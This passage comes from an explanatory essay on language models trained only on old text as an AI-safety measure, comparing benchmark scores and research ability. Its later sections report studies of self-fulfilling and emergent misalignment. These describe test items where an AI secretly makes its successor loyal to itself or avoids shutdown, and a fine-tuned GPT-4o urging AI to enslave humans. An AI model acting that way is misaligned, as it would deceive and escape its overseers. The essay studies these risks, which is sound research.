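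Builders would also need to start again from the base model. Willison (2025) describes an experiment on "subliminal learning" in which a model tuned to prefer owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This worked only when both models shared the same base. Claude and talkie don't, so this particular effect should not carry Claude's traits into talkie. But if the current conversational talkie generated training examples for a fresh copy of its own base model, it could pass on habits it learned from Claude, even if the examples contained nothing modern.

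## What ability is lost?

The cleanest measure of the ability lost to an old cutoff comes from comparing talkie with a modern twin that Levine and colleagues trained. The twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of computation in training, but it learned from FineWeb's web pages instead of text from before 1931. Differences between the two models should therefore come mostly from the text.

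The two models perform similarly on language understanding and numeracy, but talkie does worse on knowledge. Part of that gap is unavoidable because some of the questions concern things that nobody knew in 1930, and removing those questions roughly halves it. The rest looks like a real deficit, but it may be somewhat smaller than it seems, because a filter for anachronistic questions could easily miss those whose accepted answers have changed since 1930. For example, "What causes most stomach ulcers?" contains nothing modern, but the accepted answer changed in the 1980s from stress and diet to a bacterium.

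Because the two models had the same design and used the same computation, each must have read about 260 billion tokens. That was all of talkie's training text but less than 2% of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, so the twin could have trained for more than fifty times as long without repeating any text. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, FineWeb has enough text to train a model with 750 billion parameters, using over 3,000 times the computation. The comparison suggests that old text is about as good as web text, token for token, for some abilities, but not that a model limited to old text can match one without that limit.

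### Scores on standard tests

Luo and colleagues gave several vintage models three widely used tests. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge consist of school science questions, nearly all with four possible answers. In HellaSwag, the task is to pick the most plausible of four endings to a short description of an everyday scene. The model's choice is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, so it doesn't need to be able to hold a conversation. Guessing would score about 25%.

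| Base model | Cutoff | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
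| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

TimeCapsuleLLM does little better than guessing on any of the tests. TypewriterLM matches GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, only on ARC-Challenge. talkie beats GPT-2 XL on both science tests but is just one point ahead on HellaSwag, despite having more than eight times as many parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size, leads it by 16 to 22 points.

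### Why the scores are lower

A vintage model could score lower than a modern one because it was trained on less text, because that text was badly transcribed or omits whole subjects, or because the tests use unfamiliar modern wording. Experiments so far have only partly separated these causes.

Talkie and its twin were trained on about the same amount of text, so the amount can't explain talkie's deficit. It is the obvious explanation for much of Qwen3-4B's lead, because Alibaba reports training the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly 140 times talkie's total. The amount of text probably also explains some of the difference between vintage models. TypewriterLM, whose collection is about a fifth the size of talkie's, scores 8 to 14 points lower than talkie. But talkie is also a larger model and its training text runs 17 years later, so this comparison can't isolate the effect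 of the amount of text.

Transcription errors seem to matter less for these scores than the 70% learning efficiency of cleaned OCR text might suggest. Levine and colleagues plot average accuracy against training computation, and it stays roughly between 20% and 60% as computation grows from 10¹⁷ to 10²² FLOP, so each tenfold increase adds at most about 8 points on average. If 70% efficiency means that 30% of the computation is wasted, cleaned text loses about 0.15 of a tenfold increase (log₁₀ 1/0.7), or a little over one point. Uncleaned text, at 30% efficiency, would lose about four points. This calculation is rough, and errors could harm knowledge of rare facts more than general ability.

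The effect of missing subjects is harder to measure. FineWeb contains computer code and talkie's training text contains none, which largely explains why the twin is so much better at programming. The school science tests include questions about discoveries made after 1913, which Luo and colleagues did not remove, so the table understates TypewriterLM's accuracy on science known by then. Levine and colleagues suspect that the mix of subjects and poor transcription together explain talkie's remaining deficit, but they haven't measured the two effects separately. Training another twin on present-day books with artificial OCR errors added would be one way to do that.

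The evidence on wording is better. Luo and colleagues removed HellaSwag questions that depended on knowledge or culture from after 1800, which left 5,362 of the original 10,042. The remaining questions cover subjects such as cooking, fishing and family life. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to produce 2,048 questions rewritten in the style of the period, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

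| Base model | Original | Later topics removed | Rewritten in old style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |

Removing later topics barely changed the scores, but changing the wording had a large effect. With the wording changed, Qwen3-4B's lead over TypewriterLM fell from 30 points to 14, and its lead over talkie fell from 15 points to less than 2, a gap that could be due to chance given the number of questions. Standard tests favour models trained on modern prose.

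About three quarters of the narrowing came from a drop in Qwen3-4B's score, and TypewriterLM gained only 3.8 points, so the result doesn't mean that TypewriterLM was almost as able as Qwen3-4B all along. talkie's gain from the rewriting was too small to distinguish from chance, perhaps because prose from 1930 is already fairly close to the original wording. The rewriting may also have changed the difficulty, since a modern model rewrote the wrong endings as well as the right ones.

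For *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions whose answers come from texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. In one version of the test, the model assigns a probability to the period answer and to each of three to seven alternatives, which are either factually wrong or written in an anachronistic style.

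| Base model | Filling in missing text | Writing to fit a given context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| talkie's modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |

On questions about the period, talkie beats its twin in every category, including knowledge. Size helps little with knowledge and inference, since a version of Qwen 2.5 with a tenth of the parameters scored 37.0% on them. At filling in missing text, the larger Qwen model does worse than chance, which would be 12.5% even with eight options. It must have often picked the modern-sounding alternatives.

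talkie's advantage may be exaggerated, because many of the source texts came from Institutional Books, which is also part of talkie's training text. It may simply have read some of the answers. Underwood and colleagues checked four modern models for memorized passages and found no sign of any, but that check didn't cover talkie. Still, this test is closer to the safety proposal than HellaSwag is, because it rewards predicting the writing of the period.

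### What a cutoff of 2015 or 2020 costs

A recent cutoff avoids most of these problems. The text is plentiful, nobody has to transcribe it, and its style matches that of the tests. Yan and colleagues' yearly DatedGPT models give the best estimate of the ability still lost, because they differ only in the date of their training text. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. The table also includes PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about physical objects with two answer choices per question. The models were given five worked examples before each question.

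| DatedGPT cutoff | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 68.2% | 36.0% | 49.0% | 70.2% | 55.9% |
| 2020 | 68.5% | 37.8% | 52.6% | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| 2022 | 68.7% | 36.8% | 52.7% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| 2024 | 71.6% | 40.2% | 54.6% | 71.3% | 59.4% |

A model with a 2015 cutoff scores about 3.6 points lower than one with a 2024 cutoff, and a model with a 2020 cutoff scores about 2 points lower. The conversational versions, tested without worked examples, show nearly the same losses, at 3.8 and 2.2 points. These differences are small. The 2019 base model scored a point lower than the models with the next earlier and next later cutoffs, so a gap of one point means little.

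The ability lost with the 2020 cutoff is entirely due to improvements after 2022. These could come from better web pages, more machine-written text, or copies of the test questions, which were published between 2018 and 2020 and may have since spread across the web. If either of the last two explanations is right, the later models' advantage comes partly from material that researchers would want to exclude from the training data for a test or a safety proposal.

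The loss in ability may not stay small for larger models and harder tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, every DatedGPT model scored about 25%, the same as guessing. The models were too weak for the exam to measure what they lost by training on older text.

ChronoGPT extends the comparison back to 1999. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, the 1999 version won 12.6% of its comparisons with a small Qwen model, the 2005 version 13.2%, the 2010 version 16.2% and the 2024 version 16.8%. The 2010 version thus won almost as often as the 2024 version, and the 1999 version won a quarter less often. All the versions learned to converse from the same pre-2000 examples, so the difference should come mainly from pretraining.

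Kelly and colleagues report that a researcher must give up "very little" performance to keep later knowledge out of a model. Their larger model, PIT-4B, has about 4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. The table compares its 2024 version with other models, tested without worked examples. The average covers seven tests.

| Model | PIQA | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
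| ChronoGPT (2024) | 66.5% | 43.9% | 52.5% | 48.9% |
| PIT-4B (2024) | 78.9% | 72.2% | 54.4% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 74.8% | 62.0% | 72.2% | 58.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 80.0% | 76.0% | 81.8% | 69.2% |
| LLaMA-7B | 79.7% | 76.0% | 72.1% | 66.1% |

These results show a larger loss than "very little" suggests. PIT-4B nearly matches Google's Gemma-3-4B on PIQA, but trails it by 27 points on ARC-Easy and by 11 on average. Overall it performs like Gemma-3-1B, a model a quarter of its size. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no test included in the average, it scored 63.0%, when always answering "yes" would score about 62%.

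The cutoff can't explain this gap, because PIT-4B's training text runs to the end of 2024, nearly two years after Meta released LLaMA-7B. Kelly and colleagues attribute the gap largely to scale, and their improvement over ChronoGPT supports this. But LLaMA-7B scored 18 points higher on ARC-Easy with less than twice as many parameters and about the same number of training tokens. The choice of text probably matters too. DatedGPT was trained on pages selected for educational value and scored 52.0% on the same test, close to PIT-4B, with a tenth of the text and a third of the parameters.

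PIT-4B is less useful for measuring how much ability a model loses with an earlier cutoff. Kelly and colleagues trained a single model on web pages in chronological order and saved a copy at the end of each year. The 2015 copy was therefore trained on older text, and much less of it, than the 2024 copy. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) keeps the amount of training equal by using 1.2 billion tokens for every yearly model. Only 0.3 billion tokens were available for the 2010 model, so it was trained on them about four times.

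PIT-4B and talkie used similar amounts of training computation, about 2.5 × 10²² and 2 × 10²² FLOP respectively. Their scores on the two science tests are within about a point and a half of each other, but PIT-4B leads by 22 points on HellaSwag. Different teams ran the tests, and the models differ in size, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, it fits the idea that talkie's losses are concentrated in particular subjects and styles, since HellaSwag's everyday scenes resemble the instructions and descriptions common on the web.

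Financial tests also suggest that a recent cutoff reduces ability only slightly. Yan and colleagues had models label 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price, then simulated trading on the labels. They measured success by the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility. When each year's headlines were labelled by the previous year's version of PIT-4B, the ratio was 3.37. When the 2024 version labelled all of them, it was 3.52, even though that version had the benefit of hindsight. The conversational DatedGPT models scored 3.20 and 3.65 in the same two set-ups.

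These results depend heavily on the method. Yan and colleagues found that fine-tuning PIT-4B to follow instructions cut its ratio from 3.37 to 0.86. Kelly and colleagues used the model's internal representation of each article instead of asking for a label, and found that the fine-tuned version did better than the base model.

For the safety proposal, a 2020 cutoff therefore reduces ability only slightly, at least in small models. But the cutoffs early enough to keep real AI systems out of the text reduce it the most.

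### Would a trillion old tokens be enough to match GPT-3.5?

Levine and colleagues project that a trillion old tokens would be enough. That would be reasonable if a model learned as much from old text as Chinchilla did from modern text. Chinchilla, the model behind the 20-to-1 rule, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, close to the 70.0% that OpenAI reported for GPT-3.5.

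talkie's present scores suggest that it doesn't. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 also describes smaller versions of the model. The 13-billion-parameter version read 300 billion tokens, so it used about as much computation as talkie, and it scored 63.8% on ARC-Easy and 70.9% on HellaSwag. talkie's scores of 55.8% and 49.8% are closer to those of the 1.3-billion-parameter version, which scored 53.8% and 54.7% with about an eighth of the computation.

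Suppose this handicap stays constant as vintage models grow. A trillion tokens is enough for about 3 × 10²³ FLOP of training, which would then be equivalent to about 4 × 10²² FLOP of training on GPT-3's text. The resulting model would be somewhat better than GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version, but well short of the full GPT-3 and further from GPT-3.5. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because modern tests understate what vintage models can do and better transcription should help. Training a larger model on the text several times would also help, but would take much more compute.

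A vintage model would lack some of GPT-3.5's abilities in any case. GPT-3.5 could write useful programs because it had read a great deal of code, and text from before 1931 contains none. MMLU includes computer security and other subjects that didn't exist then. A vintage model might match GPT-3.5 at understanding a passage or reasoning about a situation familiar in 1930, which would be a large improvement on talkie, but it seems unlikely to match GPT-3.5's general usefulness.

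Even a complete success would leave vintage models far behind the leading models of late 2026. GPT-3.5, from 2022, often made mistakes in multi-step school arithmetic problems. Today's leading models complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved famous mathematical conjectures. More old text can't close that gap. By the 20-to-1 rule, Inkling's 45 trillion training tokens support about 2,000 times as much training computation as a trillion tokens of old text. Leading models also gain much of their ability from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

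Commercial models do better than vintage models even at writing about the past. Vintage models led on the *Chronologic* questions when the test compared the probabilities of prepared answers, but they couldn't compete with commercial models when Underwood and colleagues had the models write their own answers. Claude, a modern model, judged the content against real answers from the period, and two smaller programs judged whether the style was authentic and fitted the date. None of the models, vintage or commercial, was fully convincing as a writer from the period.

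## Could such a model do research that is useful now?

Hubinger and colleagues raise the objection to their own proposal that training only on old text wastes most of the available text and limits what anyone can ask the model, so a rival who uses all of it will build a stronger one. They also expect less careful teams to have equally good predictors soon after the first team does. A safe predictor does little to reduce the danger if it arrives years later or can't help with the problem at hand.

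Their reply is the plan described earlier, to save large, clean datasets now for later use. For a cutoff around 2023, this addresses the shortage of text fairly well. By the earlier formula for repeated text, four passes over FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would be worth about 56 trillion fresh tokens, which is more than Inkling's 45 trillion. A team in 2030 could train on that dataset with 2030's best chips and methods. The model would still know nothing discovered after 2023. It would also lack the gains that leading models get from reinforcement learning, unless the team added that and accepted that the result might no longer be a pure predictor.

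But the reply works best for recent cutoffs, which do the least to keep AI out of the training text. For a 1930 cutoff, preparing early can only mean finding and transcribing the surviving text better, and sharing the result. Willison quotes Levine's promise to try to release talkie's training text, "or at least scripts to reproduce it". Either would save later teams a lot of cleaning.

### Asking a 1930 model about alignment

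Suppose alignment researchers want a 1930 model to help them find out whether an AI system behaves well only when it is being tested. They could word the request in several ways. The middle column below is a guess at what a capable 1930 model would write.

| Request | Likely answer | What the request reveals about AI |
|---|---|---|
| "How can one detect deception in a neural network?" | an essay on nerves, or on questioning suspects | almost nothing |
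| "A bank's clerk may be honest only on days when the auditors call. How can the directors find out?" | surprise inspections, duplicate books, divided duties | nothing |
| "An inventor's calculating engine adjusts itself until examiners approve its answers. How can they learn whether it answers truly when unexamined?" | advice of some kind, or a story | machines can learn, and might deceive |
| The same, with thirty pages on how the engine works and proof that it exists | possibly useful research | most of what the cutoff removed |

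The clerk question is safe, and the answer has some use, since surprise inspections have an obvious equivalent in AI testing. But researchers can do things with an AI system that they can't do with a clerk, such as copy it, run it a thousand times on slightly different inputs and examine the numbers inside it. A model asked about a clerk won't suggest any of this, so the researchers would have to do the hardest part of the work themselves.

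Explaining more to the model makes its answer more useful, but also makes it more likely to treat AI as real. Suppose the model initially assigns odds of 1,000 to 1 that a text about a thinking machine is fiction. It will then probably continue the text as fiction. To get real research, the user has to supply evidence that the machine exists. If that evidence is 10,000 times more probable under fact than under fiction, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of fact. The model then treats the request as serious because it assigns a high probability to thinking machines existing, which the cutoff was meant to prevent.

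The damage is limited because the explanation changes only the model's input, so the next request starts without that knowledge. The user could also limit it by describing a machine clearly too weak to forge a journal article, which would keep the probability of a deceptive AI author low. That would help with research on simple systems, but the alignment problems people most want solved concern capable ones.

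### Questions that never mention AI

In pure mathematics, a 1930 model could work on an open question about prime numbers without learning who was asking or why. But ignorance of AI is least useful in mathematics, because a proof checker can verify a proof no matter who or what wrote it. A modern model is therefore fairly safe to use for mathematics, and is much better at it. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier, according to Zhang (张, 2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on reporting in *Nature*.

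Questions about institutions and ethics seem more promising in principle. Nobody can check a proposed treaty the way a computer checks a proof, so it matters more whether its author wants to manipulate the reader. Text from before 1931 covers attempts to limit battleships and ban poison gas, so a 1930 model could propose ways for states to inspect one another's arsenals, which people could then adapt to AI. But historians can read the same treaties and also know which ones failed. The model would have to contribute something they had missed, and its advice would carry the prejudices of its sources.

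Evans suggests letting a vintage model pass some experiments and reasoning to a current one, much as a chatbot calls a calculator, and notes that the key is to prevent information from the present leaking back. As with the modern judge in talkie's post-training, a yes-or-no verdict on a proof leaks very little, and a number from a calculation leaks only slightly more. To a 1930 model, either could plausibly have come from a person, since "computer" was then a job title for people who did calculations. A paragraph of explanation is far riskier because it can introduce later terms and ideas.

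The helper's reliability matters too. The vintage model still has to do the research if the current model only does arithmetic. Having the current model do the research means we again have to trust its intentions, which removes most of the reason for using a vintage model. Evans proposed the helper to make vintage models more capable, and it makes good sense for that purpose, but it does less to solve the safety problem.

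### Can a model write programs without having read any?

All of this assumes that a vintage model can produce ideas its training text doesn't contain. Levine and colleagues tested this with HumanEval, a set of short exercises in the programming language Python. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. The models got 100 attempts at each exercise, and an exercise counted as solved if any attempt was correct. This rule is generous, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would solve an exercise 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

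Even so, the vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web. The vintage models' success rate rose slowly as training computation increased. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

The best of them involved a cipher that moves each letter five places along the alphabet. The prompt gave the encoding function and asked for a decoding function. talkie copied the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. It may well, since such ciphers date from Roman times and old books explain how to reverse them. But a short formula has few symbols to change, so a model that copied it with random small errors could also find the right change within 100 attempts. A fairer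 test would compare the probability of the minus sign when the prompt asks for decoding with its probability when it asks for a second round of encoding.

The model card *talkie-1930-coder* describes a version of talkie trained further on 100,000 records of software agents at work, then tested on 446 real faults in Python projects. It fixed an average of 20 over five runs, or 4.48%. talkie's modern twin fixed 5.75% after the same extra training. These results are too close to separate reliably, and both are so low that a real difference would be hard to detect. They do suggest that a model trained on old text can learn a modern skill from further training about as well as one trained on the web. But the further training also exposed this version to information about computers, so it can't be used to test what a model with no knowledge of them would predict.

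### Would a model trained up to 1911 find general relativity?

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test, which is to train an AI system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can arrive at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence, meaning it has the full range of human mental abilities.

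A 1911 cutoff gives the model a considerable head start. By then Einstein had published special relativity, had argued that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and had predicted that gravity bends light. He took four more years to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time and find the right equations. Most of the relevant papers were in German, so a model trained mainly on English books, as talkie was, would start in a much worse position than Einstein did.

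In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy, of Google DeepMind, argues that a language model could not have come up with general relativity. The argument uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation for a puzzling result. Zahavy argues that general relativity required abduction, because Einstein had too little data for induction and nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions. Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly derive the theory's consequences if given Einstein's assumptions, but considers it "structurally incapable" of proposing them. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) extends the argument to Max Planck's proposal in 1900 that matter absorbs and emits energy in fixed amounts.

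"Structurally incapable" is a strong conclusion to draw from one historical case. Zahavy thinks language models lack a model of the physical world grounded in the senses, but Einstein also described his thought experiments in words, and a language model can learn from those descriptions. Testing the argument requires an experiment, and the attempts so far have been small.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made the best-known attempt in a project called Machina Mirabilis. Hla built GPT-1900 and gave it observations that physicists could already make at the time, hoping it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Zhang reports that the model mostly failed, and that its answers used plausible physical language but didn't show a grasp of how the phenomena were related. Its most striking answer was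 that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which sounds close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in separate packets. But the answer could have come from the physicist George Stokes, who in the 1890s described X-rays as a rapid succession of independent pulses. It also lacked the essential part of Einstein's idea, that each packet carries a fixed amount of energy, as did Stokes's description.

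The later physics models went through further stages of training. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for the photoelectric effect, the glow of hot objects and radioactive decay. The model scored 0.58 on Hla's own physics test. That score was taken at step 385 of training, when it peaked, so it is partly due to chance. Hla later built a version that scored higher.

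These experiments gave the models a good deal of help from the future:

- **The puzzles.** Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results and didn't know which ones mattered. Someone choosing three of them today does.
- **The prompts.** For general relativity, Hla included the thought experiment about a person in an accelerating lift. That was Einstein's own route to the theory, and it supplies much of the jump that Zahavy says models can't make.
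- **The training text.** According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the version on which the physics models build had extra training on physics texts from up to 1905. Planck's fixed amounts of energy date from 1900, and Hendrik Lorentz published the equations at the heart of special relativity in 1904. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* adds that the standard base model's text "includes some post-1900 data", and describes a stricter version without it.
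- **The reward.** Reinforcement learning needs something to score the answers. A scorer that recognizes progress on these puzzles has to know roughly where the answer lies, so the training pushes the model in that direction.

The models failed despite this help, but their failure is little evidence about larger models. GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion parameters and was pretrained on 22 billion tokens, about a third of the amount needed under the 20-to-1 rule. Its base model does no better than guessing on the harder of the two school science tests that Luo and colleagues used. Nobody would expect a modern model of that size to discover anything in physics either. Hla's other model, GPT-1905, is the same size but was trained on about 40 billion tokens. Its training text includes Lorentz's theory and Planck's early work, and stops just before Einstein's papers of 1905. That cutoff suits a test of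 special relativity, but it excludes several ideas that Hassabis's 1911 cutoff allows.

A cheaper approach is to disguise an old discovery and give it to a modern model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tried this with a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model. The model was given two rival accounts of the same evidence and had to identify which one reinterpreted it, as Einstein did with Lorentz's equations. It was right in 87% of 60 trials with the real names left in, but its accuracy fell to 48% when every name was replaced, and guessing would give 50%. It still got special relativity right every time, because it could recognize the formula whatever the symbols were called. Disguise would probably fail for general relativity too, since its equations are also well known, which is a good reason to train a model that has never seen them.

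Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to Zhang, the model learned something about the orbits but came up with a different, wrong law of gravity for each planetary system, so it could fit the data without finding the one rule behind them. Because the model was trained on orbits rather than historical text, the result is only indirect evidence about vintage language models.

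There is also the problem of recognizing a discovery when a model makes one. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) starts from the Good–Turing estimate, a standard way to judge how much a sample has missed. If *N* observations include *N*₁ items that appear exactly once, the chance that the next observation is something new is about

*N*₁ / *N*

For example, if 200 of 1,000 recorded facts appear only once, about a fifth of further observations should be new. The paper argues that discoveries must come from this missing part because, by definition, they aren't in the training text. Invented falsehoods come from there too, and the paper finds no boundary that fully separates them from discoveries. A historian of science can check a 1911 model's answers against Einstein's, but someone who wants new results has no known answers to check against and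 must test each proposal, which is expensive outside mathematics.

Old training text makes this even harder. Transcription errors turn common names and numbers into strings that appear only once, so a simple count would overestimate how much real knowledge is just out of reach. Information leaked from after the cutoff can also be mistaken for discovery. Zhang reports that talkie sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly, so if it reproduced a discovery from that decade, this would prove little unless someone had checked that the discovery wasn't in the training text.

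### The ability to discover AI

If a vintage model became good at discovery, it could probably also discover that thinking machines are possible. Levine and colleagues list Turing's 1936 paper "On Computable Numbers" among the later work that a 1930 model might try to reach. In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had already asked in print for a mechanical procedure that could decide whether any given statement in formal logic is valid. To prove that no such procedure exists, Turing described a machine that could carry out any calculation if given the right instructions. A 1930 model that reproduced this work would have worked out the idea of a general-purpose computer while answering a question in pure mathematics.

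The other ingredients were available too. By 1930, writers had described Babbage's engine, the algebra of logic, automatic telephone exchanges built from electrical switches, and experiments showing that nerve cells either fire fully or not at all. Claude Shannon applied the algebra to the switches in 1937, and Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts applied it to nerve cells in 1943. Evans's examples raise the same problem for a later cutoff. Evans lists the transformer, the design behind today's language models, among the ideas that a model trained on text up to 1989 might try to reinvent.

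A model that reinvented Turing's machine would know that such a machine is possible, but it would still have every reason to think that people wrote the newspapers of 1930. It would have more reason to expect machine authors in later decades, however, which strengthens the case for giving requests dates close to the cutoff. Scientists have had more than ninety years to do the research that was within reach in 1930, and what they left undone is likely to be obscure or very hard.

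Evans suggests measuring how surprising a new idea is to a model trained on text from just before the idea appeared. Builders of vintage models could measure how surprising Turing's paper is to each larger 1930 model, and do the same for ordinary mathematics papers from 1936. If Turing's paper became predictable much faster than the others as the models grew, the models would be getting closer to the idea of a general computing machine. The builders would first have to make sure that the training text contained no copy or later account of the paper.

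## Does never having read about AI make a model behave better?

So far, the safety argument has concerned a predictor that might imitate a deceptive AI's writing, but a related worry applies to ordinary chatbots. Their pretraining text includes film plots about murderous computers, news reports of chatbots that lied, and technical discussions of how an AI might escape its makers' control. Post-training then teaches the model to speak as an AI. If the model has learned that AIs scheme against people, it may behave that way itself. The AI researcher Alex Turner raised this possibility in a 2025 essay, *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models*, and the effect is now known as self-fulfilling misalignment.

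If the hypothesis is right, a model that has never read about AI should behave better, and training only on text from before a historical cutoff would give this benefit without the need to filter out writing about AI.

### Four models with different reading about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on about 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. The first model's text was unfiltered. For the second, they used lists of terms to remove general discussion of AI and hostile mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The lists flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining text, which the researchers replaced by repeating other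 documents to keep the amount of training the same. Some basic knowledge of AI remained.

The other two models read the unfiltered text plus invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of their training. The AI chooses a harmful action in one model's documents and a good one in the other's. Modern language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents as news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction.

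The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two actions to choose from. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The bad action always offers the AI some advantage, such as more resources or a way to avoid being shut down. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action when told that it was an AI assistant.

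| Text about AI in training | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left in | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Left in, with bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Left in, with good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows are the closest available test of what a cutoff might do. Removing most text about AI reduced bad choices by 14 to 18 percentage points, which supports the hypothesis. But a model choosing at random between the two options would pick the bad one half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% suggests a weak preference for good conduct. The filtered model's preference was stronger, perhaps because it relied more on how decent people behave in ordinary writing. If so, that would be encouraging for a vintage model, which has little except human conduct to learn from.

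The added bad examples had surprisingly little effect, raising the rate of bad choices by 6 points on the questions they covered and not at all on the others. After identical post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier to target in post-training. These results don't fit a simple version of the hypothesis, in which every story about a bad AI makes a model worse.

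The experiment also has limits. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, so Tice and colleagues couldn't repeat the runs to see how much the scores vary by chance, though they did vary the wording and the order of the answers. The test also asks the model to choose between two written options, which measures what it predicts an AI would do. The model may behave differently during a long task with real tools.

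### Why good examples did better than filtering

Tice and colleagues prefer adding examples of good AI behavior over filtering out harmful documents, partly because a developer doesn't have to find every harmful document, and doing both gave about the same result as adding examples alone. They also think the examples teach something that filtering can't. In many of them, an AI considers a harmful action, explains what is wrong with it and chooses otherwise. The filtered model had seen little or nothing of this, so it may not have recognized what was at stake. They compare this with research on toxic language, which found that models were easier to make safe if they had read some toxic text.

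The benefit persisted after post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Adding the examples late also worked. When 500 million tokens of them were added in the last 1% of base-model training, the model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were spread throughout. Adding the examples lowered average accuracy on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points, and filtering lowered it by about 1 point.

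This remedy conflicts with the original purpose of a cutoff. A 1930 model trained on millions of documents about honourable AIs would learn that AIs exist, and that they sometimes consider deceiving people. It might make a better assistant, but the training would also raise *p*, the earlier formula's probability of a deceptive AI. A builder could instead add period stories about stewards, bank clerks and ships' officers who resist temptation. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it isn't clear that a model would apply a steward's honesty to its own conduct once someone told it that it was a machine.

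### When one kind of bad conduct spreads

A model's behavior can also get worse after pretraining. Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. Unexpectedly, the model also sometimes gave violent advice in reply to harmless questions and wrote that AI should enslave humans. This is an example of emergent misalignment, where training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

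Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced the effect by fine-tuning on data other than code and by reinforcement learning. They found it in models that had never had safety training too, so the loss of that training can't be the only cause.

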